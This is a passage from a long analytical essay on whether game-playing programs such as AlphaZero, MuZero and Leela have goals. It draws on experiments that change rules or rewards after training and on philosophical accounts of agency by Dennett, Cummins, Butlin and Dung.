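Even this network might not search the way AlphaZero does. It seems to build one plan and repair it. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), an earlier study of the same design, concludes with low confidence that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. Repairing a single plan may be enough for Sokoban, since any route that gets every box onto a target solves the puzzle. In chess, the opponent chooses half the moves, and a player has to judge which of many possible continuations leads to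 the best result.

Goal-directedness is also easier to study in the Sokoban network than in the chess network. The targets are visible on the board and the plan starts partly from them, so researchers can see a desired outcome guiding the choice of action. Nobody has found anything comparable for "winning" in Leela's policy network.

### From look-ahead to a goal

The results on learned look-ahead don't by themselves show that Leela's network has a goal. That conclusion requires inferring that the network searches because it looks ahead, and that it has a goal because it searches for good outcomes. Each inference needs something the experiments don't provide.

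Search, as Hubinger and colleagues define it, requires several options and a score for each, so looking ahead along one line does not qualify. Someone following a recipe knows the next three steps without having compared them with alternatives. Jenner and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not test whether the network compares different lines. Cruz's work goes further by examining alternative lines, but separate calculations for each move would explain the results just as well.

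For the definition to apply, a move's score would have to depend on the outcome the network expects from that move. A defender of the argument could reply that separate calculations are enough, because the policy output scores every legal move and the program plays the one with the highest score, which is a choice between scored options. But this is true of every policy network, including one that works entirely by pattern recognition. The scores also estimate how much the search would visit each move, rather than how well the game would end.

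The experiment with the piece-movement heads comes closest to showing that the network compares outcomes. Hiding what the rook would do on h4 makes the knight move less likely, so the move's score depends partly on a consequence two moves later. A stricter experiment, which none of these studies ran, would leave the line in place and change only its result, for example by editing the activations to represent the final position as a loss instead of a win. If the network then switched to another line that it still represented as winning, that would be good evidence of such a comparison.

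A network that chose by outcome alone would not find a checkmate and then discard it for a quiet move, as this one does in the forgotten puzzles. The puzzles are still consistent with a weaker claim, that both expected outcomes and learned preferences about types of move influence its choice. People also reject sound sacrifices because they look dangerous, and we don't conclude that they aren't trying to win.

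It's also unclear how often the network uses look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues chose positions where they expected to find it, and they do not claim that it operates everywhere. Their puzzles have a single winning move and a forcing line, while most moves in a real game are choices between several reasonable options. A probe trained on puzzles is weak evidence about what the network represents in a quiet middlegame, where there may be no single line to find. Much of the network's strength in those positions could come from pattern recognition, even if it needs look-ahead to solve the hardest puzzles.

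## Changing the rules or the goal after training

The experiments on Leela's network show how it chooses moves in the game it learned, but not whether it would choose differently if the game changed. The two tests adapted from animal experiments address this by changing either the rules or which result counts as a win, while keeping the network's weights fixed.

### Winning by being checkmated

Suppose a chess program has finished training and its developers then decide that the player who gets checkmated wins. The pieces move as before, and only the value of the outcome has changed.

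If the goal were changed so that giving checkmate lost the game, the policy network on its own would still play ordinary chess, because nothing in its input describes the aim of the game. It would play any checkmate it found, and so lose.

In AlphaZero's search, the programmer only has to reverse the score for checkmate. Every simulation that reaches checkmate then returns the right result for the new game. The program would immediately stop giving checkmate in one move, since every simulation through such a move would end there and return −1. Its simulations would also stop favoring checkmate by the opponent, because the search applies the same scores to both sides.

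In unfinished positions, though, the search would still rely on the value network's estimates from the old game. Say that move A leads towards checkmating the opponent and move B leads towards being checkmated. The value network gives 0.95 to unfinished positions after A and −0.95 to those after B, while finished games return −1 after A and +1 after B. If f is again the share of simulations that reach the end of the game, then

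Q(A) = −f + 0.95 × (1 − f)

Q(B) = f − 0.95 × (1 − f)

When f, the share of simulations that reach the end of the game, is 10%, Q is still 0.755 for A and −0.755 for B. B looks better only when f exceeds 0.95 / 1.95, or about 49%. The program would probably build up a winning attack by the old standards and then avoid finishing it. The policy network would make this worse, because it gives a low prior to moves that expose the program's own king, so the search would examine those moves late.

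A strong human player would also misjudge many positions in the new game, but would know that their old judgments were now unreliable. AlphaZero's search can't take this into account, because it gives an outdated estimate the same weight in its averages as the result of a finished game.

Reversing the sign of the value network's estimates would fail for the same reason as reversing the marks in an endgame table. A lone king against a queen, for example, would get a reversed estimate close to +1, but the player with the queen would now avoid giving checkmate. To win, a player has to leave the opponent with no legal move except one that gives checkmate, which a lone king can almost never do.

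MuZero's developers could also change the score of finished games, but its search never receives that score, so the change wouldn't affect its next move. MuZero would keep giving checkmate at the first opportunity until it had trained on games with the new results.

Nobody seems to have published this experiment on a chess program, but researchers have tested MuZero on a simpler task in which one of two rewards shrinks.

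### A reward that shrinks

*The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of Mountain Car, a task in which a cart with a weak engine has to build up speed to climb a hill. In this version, the cart can finish in two places. At first it earns 4 points for reaching the top of the hill and 2 for coming almost to rest at the bottom, so the top is the better choice from most starting points.

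After MuZero had learned this, the researchers cut the reward at the top to 1. They then trained it for a while only from starting points so close to the top that the cart could not get away. MuZero could learn that the top was now worth less, but it got no new experience of the rest of the task. Adams's animals similarly learned about the nausea without pressing the lever.

Finally, the researchers let the cart start anywhere, continued the training, and regularly tested it from starting points about midway between the two finishes. A program that combined what it knew about the route with the new reward would head for the bottom from the first test. They measured the delay with a formula:

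regret = Σ (1 − share of test runs that reach the better finish) × training steps between tests

A program that switches at once scores 0. One that fails every test for 1,000 training steps and then always succeeds scores 1,000.

MuZero scored 2,240 with its best settings and between 2,460 and 6,120 with five others. Sarsa, a model-free method, scored 7,300. When Van Seijen and colleagues trained both programs on the changed task from scratch, MuZero scored 15,210 and Sarsa 12,550. Earlier training therefore cut the delay by about 85% for MuZero and about 42% for Sarsa. MuZero used its earlier knowledge much better than Sarsa, a purely habitual learner, but it didn't adjust at once.

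Doubling MuZero's search from 50 to 100 simulations per step made no substantial difference. The cart needs roughly 80 to 120 steps to reach a finish, while a tree of 50 simulations can be at most 50 steps deep. The search therefore probably couldn't reach either reward from the test positions, and its choice depended on value estimates learned under the old reward.

Search can pass this test if the rest of the program supports it. In a small grid with the same two rewards, a simple planner that recalculated the value of every position after each step passed with a score of 0, even when the researchers made it learn its model ten times more slowly. A version with the same kind of model that updated only the value of its current position did worse, scoring 1,720.

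Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, think MuZero failed partly because its value network learns only from positions in the games it has played. While the cart starts near the top of the hill, training corrects the value estimates there but leaves those for the rest of the task unchanged. Similarly, a chess program that practised reversed checkmate only in endgames could learn to play them correctly but still open the game as if trying to give checkmate.

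Wan and colleagues tested the explanation with three simple programs in a grid:

- One updated the values of positions picked at random from the whole grid.
- Another updated only the value of its current position.
- The last updated random positions too, but its model predicted two steps ahead and so depended on how the program usually behaved.

All three programs learned the original task about equally well, but only the one that used a one-step model to update random positions adapted to the new reward. The other two mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing. Sarsa, which has no model, did better than both because it kept going to the old goal and collected the 1 point that was left there. So a program that plans with a model can do worse after the goal changes than one that has no model and repeats what it learned before.

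Wan and colleagues also tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two other programs that plan or learn with a learned model, on controlling a jointed arm with two targets. Both learned the original task but, like MuZero, adapted poorly when the rewards changed.

### Moved gaps in a maze

AlphaZero should cope better with changed rules, because a programmer can give its search the new rules directly. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, tested this with mazes on an 8×8 grid. The program has to get from the top left corner to the bottom right, past two horizontal walls that each have a gap near the left or right end. They trained AlphaZero programs with the gaps on opposite sides, then moved one or both gaps. The search received the new maze, while the network kept its old weights.

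When both gaps moved, which reverses the best route, ordinary AlphaZero search failed, and larger search budgets didn't noticeably improve it. Some of the cause lies in the way a wrong estimate gets corrected. Bumping into a wall costs nothing except time, and each lost step reduces the value of the eventual reward by 5%. Suppose that the network gives a high value to a square beside a gap that is now closed, and half that value to the true route. A line of search has to include 14 bumps in a row before its estimate falls below the other one, since

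0.95¹⁴ = 0.49

The average over all the simulations falls more slowly still.

Tamassia and Böhmer fixed this with three changes to the search. They set the constant c in the selection rule to zero, so that the search always follows the highest estimate. They kept the relevant part of the search tree from one move to the next. They also removed any move that returns to a position already visited on the same line, which ends the bumping at once. The table gives the results when both gaps moved, which they plotted as curves over different budgets.

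| Search | Small budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AlphaZero | Fails | Still fails |
| All three changes | Close to the best possible | Close to the best possible |
| Without zero c (c = 1 instead) | Clearly weaker | Partly catches up |
| Without keeping the tree | Weaker still | Partly catches up |
| Without removing loops | At or near zero | At or near zero |

In a separate check, the version without loop removal searched a tree of 512 positions, eight times the budget used in training, and still spent its simulations in the corner where the gap used to be.

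Since the weights stayed fixed, the improvement came entirely from the search. Setting c to zero also removes the exploration bonus, and with it the policy network's influence. The search recovered by ignoring the network's move priors and testing its value estimates against the real maze. When Tamassia and Böhmer changed only the selection rule in ordinary AlphaZero, using one without priors, AlphaZero improved on some mazes where only one gap had moved, but remained far behind the version with all the changes.

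These mazes are very small and have no opponent. Removing loops would help much less in chess, where wrong estimates rarely come from bumping into obstacles. Still, the experiment shows that whether a program adapts can depend on search details that matter little in the game it trained on.

### A brick on a different square

Results from a two-player game are less encouraging about search. Brick Tic-Tac-Toe uses a 7×7 board on which players try to get four in a row, and a brick makes one square unusable. The first player can always win, and the second player wins if the board fills up. In *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe*, Tan and Motani (2022) trained AlphaZero for two weeks with the brick in the centre. Playing first, it won all 100 games with search and all 100 without it against a minimax program with a hand-written evaluation, which the researchers use as a stand-in for perfect play.

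The researchers then moved the brick one square diagonally, and AlphaZero lost all 100 games, whether it used no search, 100 simulations per move or 1,000. It didn't need a new strategy, because Tan and Motani give a winning plan that works for both brick positions.

Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search, which uses random games in place of a network, won 9 of 100 games against the same opponent when it ran 1,000 simulations and 51 when it ran 10,000. The results were the same for both brick positions. So with 1,000 simulations, AlphaZero's trained network was a worse guide to the new position than random play.

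A score of 0–100 may exaggerate the failure, because two programs that make few random choices can repeat nearly the same game. Tan and Motani also tested every possible brick position in ten games each. The table shows how many of these 490 games AlphaZero won when it played first.

| Brick positions in training | 100 simulations per move | 1,000 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| One | 28.4% | 74.3% |
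| Two | 62.4% | 84.7% |
| Three | 90.4% | 98.6% |

More search and more varied training both helped. For the program trained on one position, searching ten times as much raised the win rate by 46 percentage points, so search was clearly making up for a network that didn't fit the new game. Adding two more brick positions to training raised it by 62 points. In the position where AlphaZero had lost every game, it won all 100 after training on two other brick positions.

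The network's input includes a grid that marks the brick's position, so the network always received the information it needed. Training used only one brick position, so that grid never changed and the network could learn to win without using it.

### New mazes for MuZero

In both of these experiments the search had the correct new rules. MuZero has to search with its learned model instead, and Hamrick and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. They trained MuZero programs on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in their small Pacman game, then tested them on new mazes, some from the same generator as the training mazes and others of a different type.

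With the learned model, scores rose very slightly as the search increased to 125 simulations per move, then dropped sharply. The researchers again attribute the drop to accumulating model errors. They then gave the search an exact simulator of the game, as AlphaZero has. The gains were larger, especially for programs trained on few mazes, and scores began to fall only at 3,125 simulations. But the scores levelled off far below what a program reaches by training directly on the new mazes.

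Hamrick and colleagues conclude that if the policy and value outputs don't carry over to a new setting, search can't compensate, and if they do, it is unclear why the program needs a model to adapt. Results from Brick Tic-Tac-Toe suggest that this is too strong. The same network won 28.4% or 74.3% of games there, depending on the amount of search, so search can add a lot when the network is partly right. A short game on a small board also helps search, because more lines of play reach a real result.

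### How accurate MuZero's model is

There is a more basic reason to expect MuZero to struggle with a new rule or goal. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained up to 30 MuZero programs on each of three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and playing the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards that the learned model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards those actions actually earned.

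For action sequences the program itself chose, the predictions were very accurate one or two steps ahead but got worse over longer sequences, even within the five or ten steps that training covers. For other sequences, the error was larger the less likely the sequence was under the program's policy. He and colleagues found this in all three tasks, and the pattern seemed to get clearer with more training, possibly because the program's behaviour became less varied.

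The study also used models saved early in training to evaluate the better policies that the same program learned later. The errors were large in the pole-balancing and Lunar Lander tasks. Searching with such a model can't reveal that a much better way of playing exists if the program has never played that way.

To see how this affects planning, He and colleagues replaced the policy network's priors with equal probabilities for every action and the value network with random play inside the model, so that the result depended on the model alone. The search then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and in the pole task it did much worse than the same search with the true rules. The learned model worked better with the trained priors. In the pole task, they confirmed that these priors kept the search on action sequences where the model's errors were smaller.

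The policy prior keeps MuZero's search in the parts of its model that are more accurate, which helps in the game it trained on but hinders it when the game changes. A program that now wins by being checkmated has to examine lines its old policy avoided, in which it exposes its own king. Even if a programmer could insert the new goal into MuZero's search, the model would be least reliable on these lines. Removing the prior helped AlphaZero in the mazes, but it would send MuZero's search into the parts of its model with the largest errors.

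### Positions that can't exist

MuZero's model can also depart from the rules altogether. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained an extra network to turn MuZero's hidden states back into pictures of the board, which had little effect on how well MuZero played. They used the network to examine a search tree for Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row.

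The search tree contained moves onto occupied points and continued past the end of the game. In one line of play, White completed a row of five after Black had already won. The pictures of these impossible positions were blurry, which suggests that the model had not learned to represent them. Such positions made up more of the tree late in a game and in larger searches.

The value estimates were hardly affected. In the line where White completed a row too late, the estimate still favoured Black. Guei and colleagues extended 500 games beyond their final positions and found that the estimates stayed accurate for about ten more steps. MuZero's training on finished games should produce this result.

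MuZero has learned something that works like the rule that the first row of five wins, but not as a rule that anyone can find and edit. If Gomoku changed so that the first row of five lost, MuZero's learned model would keep carrying the old result through the search tree, and no simulation would return the new one.

Guei and colleagues also suggest why an inaccurate model still plays well. In Go, the model's value errors partly cancel, so the average over a line of 15 or 30 positions is more accurate than the estimates deep in the line. More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, but thousands of them lowered scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman. After a change of goal, averaging would not help, because nearly all the estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

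### Where the beliefs and the goal are

When the rules or the goal change, only AlphaZero's search adapts without training, and only as far as the lines of play it examines reach correct information. In the mazes, adapting required a redesigned search. In Brick Tic-Tac-Toe, more search helped in most positions but failed completely in one. The networks adapt only through training, and so does MuZero's search.

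The reversed checkmate example shows that AlphaZero's networks contain part of its goal as well as beliefs about how to reach it. A value estimate of 0.95 combines a prediction that the game will end in checkmate with a judgment that checkmate is good, and the two can't be separated using the number alone. Close to the end of the game, AlphaZero's search can change the goal and keep its predictions, because the programmed rules determine what happens and a separate score determines how good it is, but further from the end it has only the combined estimate.

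Leela's network is a partial exception, because it predicts wins, draws and losses separately. Suppose a player needs a win, so a draw is as bad as a loss. Position X has a 10% chance of a win, 85% of a draw and 5% of a loss, while position Y has 40%, 20% and 40%. Under the usual scoring, X is worth 0.05 and Y is worth 0, so the program prefers X. If a programmer scores a draw as −1, X is worth −0.8 and Y is worth −0.2, and the program switches to Y without retraining. The predictions would be slightly out of date, because they come from games in which neither player had to win. If checkmate were reversed, the predictions would be useless, because both players would be pursuing a different goal.

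The networks' failure to respond may also have more to do with their training than with what networks can do. The policy and value outputs learned to use the brick's position once it varied between games. If developers trained a chess network on games with several winning conditions, and marked the current one in its input, it might learn to play for whichever one applied. It would then respond to a change of goal without retraining or search, at least among the goals it had trained on.

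## The whole system as the agent

In AlphaZero, the rules define a win, the networks evaluate positions and the search compares moves. This suggests that only the program as a whole has the goal of winning.

### A queen that comes out too early

A description can fit a whole program without fitting anything inside it. Dennett (1978), in *Brainstorms*, recalls the designer of a chess program criticising a rival program by saying "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark is useful because an opponent who believes it can expect to chase the queen around the board. The rival program represents many other things explicitly, but nothing in it means "I should get my queen out early". The tendency comes from its computations as a whole.

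Dennett was replying to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who, on Dennett's reading, held that to believe something is to have a sentence for it in an inner code. Dennett thinks that beliefs and desires belong to the whole person or program, while the parts have other kinds of representations about other topics. He imagines two robots with equivalent programs that compute in different ways. Because the same beliefs predict the actions of both robots, he attributes those beliefs to each.

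Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, agrees that such descriptions are useful, but he wants to know what in the program makes them true. He considers several possibilities:

- The program might consider its weaker pieces first and turn to the queen only if none of their moves scores well. If its evaluation rewards aggression, few opening moves score well, so it reaches the queen too soon.
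- Good opponents might draw the queen out, by leaving the program no other way to protect its knights. Cummins says that early queen moves are then the opponents' goal.
- The programmer might have written an instruction to deploy the queen early. The program would follow the instruction without representing it, and couldn't reason about it or check it against evidence. Cummins attributes the belief to the programmer in this case.

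KataGo's losses to the ring attack resemble the case where opponents draw the queen out. In those games, KataGo builds a large ring around a small group because the adversary has learned to make it do so, although an observer could predict many of KataGo's moves by assuming that it wants to build the ring.

AlphaZero's scoring rule resembles an instruction from the programmer. The program applies the rule that checkmate is worth +1 but has no representation of the rule to reason about. It does represent how good a move is, because applying the rule produces numbers that the search stores and compares.

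Dennett also explains how a whole with a goal can consist of parts without one. An AI programmer can begin by describing a program as a committee of intelligent members, each with its own task, then divide each member into less clever ones. Eventually each member only has to do something like pick the larger of two numbers, which needs no intelligence. AlphaZero's selection rule does this when it follows the move with the highest score. If Dennett is right, we shouldn't expect to find a component that is trying to win, and not finding one is no evidence that the program isn't trying to win.

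### The argument for the combination

The argument that only the combination has the goal has four premises:

1. A system has the goal of winning only if something in it makes winning count as good, it can judge which positions are likely to lead to a win, and it chooses moves by comparing those judgments.
2. In AlphaZero, the rules make winning count as good, the networks judge positions, and the search compares moves.
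3. None of these parts does all three jobs alone.
4. The whole program does all three.

The first premise is close to the psychological definition of goal-directed action. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes the more demanding kind of goal-directedness in similar terms but also recognises a minimal kind based on Dennett's intentional stance. Under the minimal definition, the first premise is false and a policy network could by itself have the goal of winning.

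The second premise is too simple, because the value network supplies both the standard and the judgment in MuZero, and in AlphaZero whenever a line of play stops before the end of the game. The argument can still hold, because it only requires that no part does every job.

A comparison from Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, supports the third premise. A heart can do its job well or badly, but it is not an agent. The value and policy networks also have jobs, but neither network's job is to win. The value network's job is to predict results, and it does this well when it gives −1 to a lost position. The policy network does its job when it matches the search's visit shares, even if the search has chosen a losing move.

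### Playing to win with parts missing

One objection to treating the whole system as the agent is that networks without search, such as Leela's policy network, still seem to play to win. A defender of the view can reply that such a network either does all three jobs in its weights, and so is a complete system itself, or plays well without having a goal in the demanding sense.

This reply fits any result, so it is a weak defence. If the network does all three jobs, the third premise is false, but the experiments on learned look-ahead haven't settled whether it does.

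The opposite objection is that a search can play to win without trained networks. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search won about half its games of Brick Tic-Tac-Toe when it ran enough simulations. It does all three jobs, since the rules define which results are good, random games give a rough judgment of positions, and the search compares moves. Its judgments are crude, but so are those of a human beginner who is trying to win.

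AlphaZero's search doesn't need the networks when a position is close enough to the end of the game for the search to reach final results. In those positions, the search and the rules alone meet the requirements of the first premise. The argument therefore supports attributing the goal to any set of parts that does all three jobs, not only to the whole program. AlphaZero contains more than one such set. The rules, the search and the value network are enough in any position, and the policy network mainly helps the search use its simulations well.

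### Where the system ends

If AlphaZero's goal belongs to several parts together, it isn't obvious where to stop adding parts. Candidates include the electricity supply, without which the program would not play; the training process, which gave the value network its standard for judging positions and which Kenton and colleagues count as an agent; and the DeepMind researchers who chose the reward. Dennett quotes the psychologist B. F. Skinner's remark that the skin is "not that important as a boundary", and a computer program has no comparable physical boundary.

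The boundary of the system looks less arbitrary if we ask what happens when each candidate part is changed, rather than removed. Removing the electricity stops the program, but switching to a different power station would not make it pursue a different outcome. Reversing the score for checkmate would change the outcome it pursues, at least near the end of the game. If the researchers decided during a match that they wanted AlphaZero to lose, its moves would stay the same unless someone edited the program. So the electricity and the researchers' wishes are outside the system that chooses the move.

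If the researchers had wanted something different before training, they would have chosen a different reward and so produced a different program. The researchers and the training process therefore help explain why AlphaZero plays for wins rather than for material, but they mostly don't help explain why it played a particular bishop move.

There is more than one reasonable way to draw the system's boundary. Changing the policy network can change AlphaZero's move without changing which result counts as good. The network is therefore part of the system if the system is whatever determines the move, but not if the system is whatever determines the outcome the program pursues.

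Some researchers conclude that there is no need to find the true agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) takes an "as-if" approach, describing mathematically what it means to treat a system as an agent and taking no position on whether a real agent must meet further conditions. A commenter on *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* similarly thinks that whether something is an agent depends on how well a model of it as an agent describes it, and that this is separate from the question of what concepts its programmers used.

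Some descriptions of a system as goal-directed are better than others. Dung holds that even minimal goal-directedness consists of objective patterns in behaviour. A pocket calculator does not qualify, because there is no state that it keeps seeking out, and saying that it wants correct answers doesn't help predict what it will display. Treating the whole of AlphaZero as a player that wants to win is a good way to predict who will win, but treating its value network that way predicts almost nothing, because the network's output depends on who is ahead, whichever side that is.

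### Between habit and planning

Psychology offers a different way to think about the parts. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, propose that people plan a few steps ahead and then rely on values they have stored from experience. They call this "plan-until-habit". If k is the number of steps a person plans, the value of a choice is

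value = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ × (stored value of what follows)

Each r is a reward the person expects on the way, and γ discounts later rewards. At k = 0 the choice depends entirely on the stored value, which is pure habit. As k grows without limit, the stored value drops out and the choice is purely goal-directed. Most earlier experiments used tasks too short to show anything between these extremes.

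Keramati and colleagues designed a task with three stages. At each of the first two, a person chose between two pictures, and each picture led to one particular next state 70% of the time and to another otherwise. The person then reached one of four final states, only one of which contained a point. The point stayed there for about five rounds and then moved.

The table shows whether each strategy favours repeating the first choice in the round after a person wins the point, which is the informative round.

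| How the person reached the point | Plans both steps (k = 2) | Plans one step, then habit (k = 1) | Habit only (k = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual result both times | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Usual result, then an unusual one | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Unusual result, then a usual one | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Unusual result both times | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

A person who plans both steps heads for the final state where the point was. Someone who plans only one step heads for the middle state that came before the point, even if it led there by luck. Someone acting from habit repeats whatever they did before winning.

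Keramati and colleagues tested 30 students, giving half of them two seconds per response and the other half 0.7 seconds. At the first stage, both groups' choices fitted a mixture of two-step planning and one-step planning followed by habit, with no pure habit. The hurried group relied more on the shallower strategy. At the second stage, where only one step was left to plan, the estimated weight of habit was 0.37 for the group with more time and 0.59 for the hurried group. The groups were small, and the effect of one-step planning was not statistically significant in every comparison, but the results suggest that people plan fewer steps ahead when they have less time.

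Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, write that both humans and machines use this scheme. AlphaZero fits it well, with the value network supplying the stored values.

### Game programs on the scale

| Player | What it works out for this move | What it takes from training | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
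| Policy network alone | Nothing outside the network | Move probabilities | Habit (k = 0) |
| Value network, one move deep | The position after each legal move | An estimate of each position | One step from habit (k = 1) |
| AlphaZero with search | Lines of different lengths, using the real rules | An estimate at the end of each unfinished line | In between, and fully goal-directed on lines that finish the game |
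| MuZero with search | Lines of different lengths, using its learned model | The model, and an estimate at the end of each line | In between, even when the game is nearly over |

The scale explains why AlphaZero's search can look thoroughly goal-directed while depending so much on the networks. In chess, every reward before the end of the game is zero and there is no discount. Apart from the change of sign between the two players, the formula for an unfinished line reduces to

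value = stored value of the position after k moves

At each move, the search computes which position a line of play leads to, but its estimate of how good that position is comes entirely from training. Increasing the search depth k applies more of the game's real rules, but adds no information about the goal until the line reaches the end of the game.

Atari games have rewards along the way, so MuZero's search can add some predicted points itself. Suppose a game gives one point at every step without end. With MuZero's discount of 0.997, the share of the total value in the next 50 steps is

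1 − 0.997⁵⁰ = 14%

With 50 simulations, a line can't be longer than 50 steps, so the stored estimate supplies at least 86% of any line's value.

The programs also differ from the formula in ways that make a single number for k misleading. AlphaZero plans much further along some lines than others, and it averages over them. Keramati and colleagues leave for future work trees searched to different depths, and other ways to estimate values, such as the simulated games in Monte Carlo tree search. They also mention more extreme forms of habit than stored values. The policy network may be closer to one of these, because it gives each move a probability without estimating how good the result would be.

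A more serious difficulty is that AlphaZero's habits come from planning. In the psychological model, a habit stores the rewards that followed past choices, while AlphaZero's policy network stores the results of searches. Placing it at k = 0 accounts for planning during play but not for the planning that went into its training. Leela's policy network has also learned to look ahead. When it uses information about the third move to choose the first, it does some planning during play, so its k should probably be a little above zero on hard puzzles.

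Even with these complications, the scale describes what each addition does better than a choice between "has a goal" and "has no goal". Adding one move of search to the value network and adding a million simulations change the program in the same direction by different amounts, and a goal doesn't appear at any particular simulation. But the scale doesn't determine whether a player at k = 0 has a weak goal or none. Dung thinks that habitual control still shows preferences between states of the world. Under the structural definition, such a player has no goal unless its network compares options internally.

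### Whether the goal is AlphaZero's own

The combination view and the scale both assume that winning is AlphaZero's goal in some sense. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current AI systems are not genuine agents, partly because they are rigidly bound by objectives that people programmed in advance. AlphaZero seems to be a clear example, since DeepMind's researchers decided that a win is worth +1 and the program can't decide to prefer a draw. On this view, winning is the researchers' goal, and AlphaZero only pursues it on their behalf.

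One reply, from Dung's account, is that a theory of agency should not depend too much on where an agent came from. Evolution gave people hunger, but we still consider eating their goal, not evolution's. Likewise, an outside source shouldn't by itself disqualify a program's goals.

The sceptic can answer that people can examine what evolution gave them and sometimes reject it, as someone on hunger strike does. This difference is real, and Dung's account allows for it because he distinguishes five dimensions of agency. AlphaZero does fairly well on some of them. Dung uses a chess engine as an example of minimal goal-directedness, and says AlphaGo's simulations are enough to show it can plan. By his criteria, AlphaZero would do badly at acting for reasons, which he thinks may require reflecting on those reasons and approving or rejecting them.

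AlphaZero gets a mixed result on his dimension of autonomy. A system is highly autonomous if it relies on what it learns more than on what its designers built in, and if it can develop goals they did not intend. AlphaZero learned nearly everything it knows about how to win, but its designers set winning as the goal.

Butlin gives a different reply, which depends on the system's history. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory, in which an agent must learn to respond to something in its environment through an internal state that indicates it, as when a bird learns to eat red pellets. Butlin thinks this is too generous, because AlexNet, a network that learned to label photographs, would also be an agent. AlexNet's labels don't affect which photograph comes next, and each label is scored separately in training.

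In reinforcement learning, an action that earns no immediate reward can gain value because of what it makes possible later. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour and argues that it is what makes reinforcement learners agents. AlphaZero's training as a whole fits this description, since a quiet move can get a high value by leading to a win many moves later. On this view, the goal comes from the program's own learning, even though people chose the reward.

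Butlin's criterion has an awkward consequence for the policy network, whose training supplies the correct answer for each position, as AlexNet's did for each photograph. Suppose one copy of a policy network learns inside AlphaZero's loop, and another with identical weights learns from a fixed file of search results. The first belongs to a system that learned by reinforcement, while the second is an ordinary imitator. If the history of learning determines whether there is a goal, one could have a goal and the other lack one, even though they play every game identically. By the same criterion, a chess program written entirely by hand would not be an agent however well it searched, although it would easily meet Dung's minimal standard.

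Search matters more in Butlin's later work. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that search forward with a model can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. This would put AlphaZero with its search in a higher class of agent than its policy network alone. Dung replies that forward search amounts only to the demanding kind of goal-directedness, and that acting for reasons requires more.

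Two papers from 2026 also define agency in ways that machines could satisfy. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that the essential property of an agent is the ability to model what would happen if it acted in various ways. AlphaZero's search does this for every move it tries, and MuZero's search does the same with a learned model. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, give a stricter definition, in which an agent's actions must come from beliefs and desires, make sense given its model of the world, and have causes that others can trace. The rules of the game serve as AlphaZero's model of the world, but the program has separate beliefs and desires only near the end of a game, if at all.

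The sceptical view is weakest where a program's play departs from what its designers wanted. KataGo's developer didn't want it to lose its rings, and nobody programmed Leela's last layer to favour quiet moves over winning sacrifices, but training produced both tendencies. KataGo's misjudged rings do seem to be a fault and not a goal, as a sceptic can say. Leela's preference for safety is harder to dismiss because it favours one kind of outcome over another, and if it counts as a goal, it is not one that Leela's designers gave it.

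### Facts and the word "agent"

Some of these disagreements are about how to use the word "agent", and would remain even if everyone knew exactly how the programs work and what they would do in every experiment. One is about the two policy networks with identical weights. Another is about whether a goal that someone else chose can be a program's own, as long as both sides agree that AlphaZero can't revise it. Where to draw the boundary around the system is partly this kind of disagreement.

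It is a question of fact whether Leela's policy network compares the results of different lines, how much of the value network's estimate reflects material or safety instead of winning, and how many simulations AlphaZero would need before it played reversed checkmate sensibly.

The two kinds of question are connected, because facts can be reasons to prefer one use of the word. Dung points out that a theory of agency can try to describe what agency really is or try to find a useful concept. Someone who takes the first view will not accept that the choice of definition is only about words. *Agency as a functional kind* takes the first view, as its title suggests. One way to support such a definition would be to show that systems which model the outcomes of their actions also share other important features, such as adapting quickly when the rules change. The evidence from game programs is mixed.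 AlphaZero's search adapted well to the changed mazes once researchers had redesigned it, but failed completely in one version of Brick Tic-Tac-Toe.
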